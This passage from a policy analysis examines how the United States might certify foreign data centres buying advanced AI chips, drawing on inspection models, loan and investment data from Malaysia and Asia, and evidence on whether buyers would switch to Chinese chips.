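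Auditors who visit only the sites that a country declares can miss others. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide because it needs well over 100 megawatts of electricity, but a few thousand chips could be hidden in an ordinary commercial building.

The International Atomic Energy Agency can't punish anyone itself. Its board can report a country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. A chip inspectorate could be more effective if the supplying governments agreed in advance to stop shipments to any site it could not inspect. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which together dominate the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them, could start such an inspectorate.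 Malaysia might accept its inspectors more readily than American ones, particularly if buyer countries had seats on the inspectorate's board.

### Four duties to assign

Any scheme has to specify who sets the standard, who inspects, who reads the reports and who can revoke a company's status. The standard is the easiest to assign. BIS and the National Institute of Standards and Technology could write it, publish it and take comments from buyers, since they have already done much of the work on cybersecurity. The section on accounting for chips and customers, which was thin in the 2025 guidelines, is the hard part, and the firms that sell assessments should not write it.

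The three levels of CMMC are a good model for inspection. Small data centres could self-report, with occasional surprise visits. Private assessors, assigned at random, could inspect medium-sized ones, and BIS and the host government could jointly inspect the largest. If BIS inspected only the 50 largest sites, twice a year each, it would need about five officers under the same assumptions as before.

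Reading the reports takes little staff time by comparison, and BIS has neglected it. If 500 data centres each filed two inventories a year and an analyst spent two days comparing each one with suppliers' records, nine or ten analysts could do the work. They would need better software, because BIS's tracking system can't flag overdue checks and supervisors have to open each record to find them. BIS plans to replace its systems, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. Until then, a named official should have to report every overdue file to the head of enforcement each month.

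Under the VEU rules, the committee of departments must be unanimous to approve a company but needs only a majority to remove one. This is a sensible starting point for revocation, because a single department can't protect a company that the others distrust. But a vote takes time, and Megaspeed kept importing chips for months while departments disagreed. BIS could therefore suspend deliveries automatically when a company refuses an inspection or misses a report, and give it 30 days to explain before the committee votes. The suspension would have to apply to server makers and distributors as well as the chip maker.

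## Do buyers accept the conditions or look elsewhere?

A data centre operator who faces surprise inspections and automatic suspensions has a reason to look for another supplier. Microsoft and the American chip companies have warned that buyers will go elsewhere, but they have mainly been talking about caps. The opposing view is that buyers will accept strict conditions because nobody else can sell them equally good chips in large numbers.

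Once a country reaches its cap, American sellers must turn away even buyers who would accept any condition the US government set. Under certification, buyers can choose whether to accept the conditions, and they will give up American chips only if the burden of the conditions outweighs the chips' advantage over the alternatives.

The conditions may add relatively little to a large buyer's costs. Suppose guards, assessors and compliance staff cost a data centre $5 million a year, or $20 million over four years. That adds 5 per cent for a company that has paid $400 million for 10,000 H100s and their servers, but 100 per cent for one that has paid $20 million for 500.

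### Complaints from the middle group

Allied governments objected to the AI Diffusion Rule as soon as it came out in January 2025. The rule included ten European Union members among the favoured partners and left out the other seventeen. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, responded that the whole union should be able to buy American chips without limits, calling this "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

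Poland had an especially good case against its place in the middle group, since it belongs to NATO and hosts about 10,000 American troops. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that "more than twenty" NATO allies were in that group. The correct number was nineteen, which is still most of the alliance.

Switzerland already had a public supercomputer, Alps, with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. A second machine of that size would have used about a fifth of the country's cap. Israel was in the middle group even though Nvidia has one of its largest development centres there.

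India's national AI programme had lined up about 18,700 GPUs by the end of January 2025, which would have fitted under the cap. But Bloomberg reported that month that Reliance, an Indian conglomerate, was planning a data centre of up to three gigawatts. That is enough to power well over a million H100s, more than the cap would have allowed.

These are good reasons to think BIS drew the groups badly, but they are weak evidence that caps drive countries towards China. The European commissioners were asking for more American chips. The caps never took effect, so nobody knows what Poland or India would have done after a refusal.

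### The industry's argument about lost sales

The Semiconductor Industry Association predicted that caps would lead foreign customers to choose other technology even if it was "less advanced and secure". It said customers would come to see the United States as an "unreliable supplier" and that Chinese companies were ready to serve them, citing Alibaba's overseas cloud business and a new Huawei data centre in Egypt.

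Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in a July 2026 interview that foreigners would not buy American services without "certainty of supply, continuity of supply" (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*). The Commerce Department had just used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two AI models worldwide, and European politicians were calling for AI that did not depend on the United States. That dispute was about models rather than chips, and a European government that wants to run its own models may even buy more Nvidia chips to do it.

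Smith's point about certainty applies to certificates as well as caps, if BIS can change the standard after a company has met it.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has used China as his main example. In May 2025 he called the export controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. The fall is good evidence that refusing to sell chips helps local competitors, but China is a poor guide to Poland or Malaysia because the United States had banned sales of Nvidia's best chips to China and the Chinese government was pressing companies to buy from domestic suppliers.

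All these companies earn money from the sales the rules restrict, so they have an interest in making the losses sound large. They are also the first to see cancelled orders, and can put figures on them when they choose. After the government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge and another $2.5 billion in sales it could not make that quarter. The association's comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, filed the same month, gave no such figure for caps. The caps were not yet in force, so it could hardly have counted cancelled orders, but its members could have listed customers already negotiating with Chinese suppliers.

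### Malaysia after the November rule

Malaysia gives a better idea of how buyers react to restrictions already in force. It has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 the government approved another 86 data centre and cloud projects worth RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion), or 35.2 per cent of all approved investment, as Mustaffa reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Not all approved projects get built, and the trade minister's count of 117 data centres presumably includes many unfinished ones, since only 55 were operating in November.

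Much of this business depends on China. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimated that more than 45 per cent of data centre capacity in Malaysia and Thailand had Chinese links. Across Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore and Indonesia, she put the share at 32 per cent based on known owners and tenants, or 63 per cent if every unknown tenant was Chinese. The new rule affects a smaller share, because these figures cover ordinary cloud computing as well as AI, and some of the linked sites have Chinese owners but non-Chinese customers.

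The Malaysian government told data centres to comply with American export rules, although Malaysian law does not require them to. After BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies, officials also advised operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

Lenders reacted more sharply. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that Citi and JPMorgan had added terms on US chip exports to a loan for Bridge Data Centres by the day before the rule took effect. Bridge belongs to the American investment firm Bain Capital and used to supply Megaspeed. The table combines later accounts from CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, and AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026).

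| Borrower or project | Amount | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | Lenders delayed their checks on the loan |
| Zankore, Indonesia | Up to $3.1 billion | Lenders signed in September, but efforts to bring in more banks have stalled |
| PaleBlueDot, for a site in South Korea | About $600 million | Lenders asked whether serving a Chinese social media company needs a licence |
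| Aolani, Singapore | $480 million | Banks asked further questions |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | One bank pulled out |
| A data centre in Thailand | $300 million | One fund pulled out |

These loans total about $11.5 billion. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that covered four loans worth $7.8 billion and found no cancelled deals. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that capital "has not fled the market, but has become more selective".

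AsiaOne reports that borrowing for data centres across Asia and the Pacific reached $36.9 billion from January to 2 December 2026, up 45 per cent from 2025. Only the last two weeks of that period came after the rule, so the total mostly reflects decisions that lenders made before it.

A former manager of a Malaysian project predicted that up to half of the signed future capacity in South-east Asia "may not happen". He said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, expecting Chinese customers to use half of it. Some of that capacity was therefore speculative, and operators might have abandoned part of it even without the rule. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) notes that Malaysian data centres faced doubts about financing and returns before the rule.

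None of this shows buyers moving to Chinese chips. According to AsiaOne, companies that rent out Nvidia chips are "scrambling to secure licences", which they would not do if they had an equally good Chinese supplier. The evidence also concerns restrictions on customers rather than national caps or certificates, which the November rule does not include. The United States meant to prevent sales that serve Chinese AI developers, so a Malaysian data centre losing one as a tenant does not count against the policy in the way that losing a Malaysian hospital or bank would.

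### Are there enough Chinese chips?

The Semiconductor Industry Association sensibly proposed judging export controls by whether foreign products are "comparable in quality and in sufficient quantities" to make the controls ineffective. For large buyers, Chinese AI chips currently fall short in both quality and quantity.

Garcia Herrero estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform 55 to 75 per cent below the H100. A buyer would therefore need roughly 2,200 to 4,000 of these chips to replace 1,000 H100s, along with more space, networking and probably electricity. The gap with Nvidia's newest chips, such as the GB300, is much wider.

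No good public figure exists for how many AI chips China exports. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them within China. Production has probably grown since, but two shortages still limit it.

One shortage is of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies cannot make enough of it, and Huawei has asked some customers to find their own, according to a report by The Information summarised in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun limited production of a recent type, but only 20 to 30 per cent of its output works, compared with roughly 70 per cent at South Korea's SK hynix (EconoTimes, *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production*). The other shortage is of factory capacity. AI chip designers have to compete with makers of phone and car chips for space at SMIC,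 China's leading chip manufacturer.

A supplier that asks its customers to supply their own memory is unlikely to equip a 100,000-chip data centre in Johor. The November rule may even reduce the number of Chinese chips available abroad. Garcia Herrero cites an Institute for Progress estimate that China rents 23 per cent of its computing power overseas. If Chinese companies lose much of that capacity, they will want more of Huawei's chips in China.

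Smaller buyers have more choice. In August 2026, three months before the rule, Brazil planned to buy two AI supercomputers, one American and one Chinese, for about R$2 billion, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026). On 3 December, Machado da Costa's *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial* (2026) reported that Serpro, the government's IT company, had finished testing Huawei equipment and was negotiating to install it.

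The November rule gives Brazil another reason to keep a Chinese supplier, though it came after the August plan and probably after Serpro began its tests. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, warns that the rule could affect the government's supercomputer purchase. The Brazilian Report (2026), in *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips*, complains that BIS never explained why Brazil was on the list, and suspects that the reason is a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok is building a data centre. Without knowing the reason, Brazil can do little to get the restriction lifted.

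Brazil's plan for one machine of each kind suggests that governments may split their orders instead of switching completely. This would cost American companies some sales and give Huawei experience abroad, but Brazil would still depend partly on American chips.

American pressure also makes it hard to tell how attractive Chinese chips are. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls. A week later a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project based on Huawei servers, and her office withdrew the remarks the next day. Malaysia may have thought the servers were inadequate or feared losing access to Nvidia.

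Customers can also turn to China for AI services and models, not just chips. A company that wants a chatbot can rent one from Alibaba's cloud or download a Chinese model. Because such customers need little or no Chinese hardware of their own, the industry's argument is stronger for them than for companies building large data centres.

While Chinese chips are scarce, a strict certificate requirement with no exemption for small orders could send more customers to China than a cap would. Caps mainly restrict large buyers, who would struggle to find enough Chinese chips and would probably wait or rent from an American cloud company. Strict certificates are hardest on small buyers, who might need only a few hundred chips that Huawei could supply. Caps will become riskier as Chinese production grows.

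### Buyers who accepted the conditions

The Gulf agreements are the main evidence that buyers will accept strict terms. The Emirates could afford any supplier but agreed to remove their Huawei equipment, and G42 and Humain both accepted American security and reporting requirements to get Nvidia's chips. If Chinese chips had been nearly as good, both companies could have bargained much harder.

However, the Gulf buyers got a lot in return, including approvals well above the old national cap. The agreements suggest that rich buyers will accept conditions if they get plenty of chips. They are weak evidence of how a smaller company would respond to the same secret terms for 500 chips.

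Certification might also attract customers, most obviously banks and government agencies that want their data in a well-guarded building. Lenders may now be just as important. A lawyer at Reed Smith told Reuters that lenders may require proof of a US licence before releasing money for chips. OCBC, a Singapore bank, has found no major compliance problems among its data centre clients, most of which serve large American cloud companies, according to CFi.CN's *AI芯片管制收紧 银行严审数据中心最终用户* (2026). A certificate could give banks similar confidence in less familiar borrowers.

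If a certificate lowered the interest rate on Zankore's $3.1 billion loan by half a percentage point, the company would save $15.5 million a year once it had borrowed the full amount, enough to pay for many guards and assessors. But Zankore's lenders are asking what would happen if the United States withdrew a licence. They would ask the same about a certificate, so it would help much less if BIS could cancel it without notice.

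### Evidence to look for in 2027

To show that a rule drives away acceptable customers, the industry would need to identify orders that buyers cancelled because of it. Those buyers should have no prohibited owners or customers, and there should be a record of what they bought instead. Companies could give BIS the buyers' names confidentially and publish the totals. A general fall in orders would not be enough evidence, because interest rates, power shortages and doubts about AI profits can also stop projects.

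Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, which lends to Zankore, suggests watching chip rental prices, Malaysia's server imports, licence approvals, cancelled leases and whether American cloud companies take over the space that Chinese tenants leave. Her list is useful because some of these outcomes would suggest that buyers are accepting the conditions, and others that they are looking elsewhere.

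| Outcome in Malaysia | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Chinese tenants leave and American cloud companies take the space | The rule has changed who uses American chips without reducing sales much |
| Chinese tenants leave and the space stays empty | American companies have lost sales, mostly ones the rule was meant to stop |
| Companies without Chinese customers wait months for licences, then cancel | Delay is costing sales to acceptable buyers |
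| The same companies install Huawei chips | The rule is pushing acceptable buyers to China |

Comparing Malaysia with a country not on the November list, such as the Philippines, would help separate the rule's effect from a general slowdown. If orders fell in Malaysia and rose by the same amount in the Philippines, the data centres would have moved and Nvidia would have lost no sales overall.

Caps are harder to test because no country now has one. The closest thing to a cap is the reported limit of 100,000 H200s each for ByteDance and Tencent. If both companies buy many more Huawei chips as soon as they reach it, that would strengthen the case that caps hurt American sales, though pressure from Beijing to buy Chinese chips could produce the same result. To test certificates, BIS could offer approval to a few dozen data centres of different sizes and record which ones apply, which drop out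 and what those that drop out buy instead.
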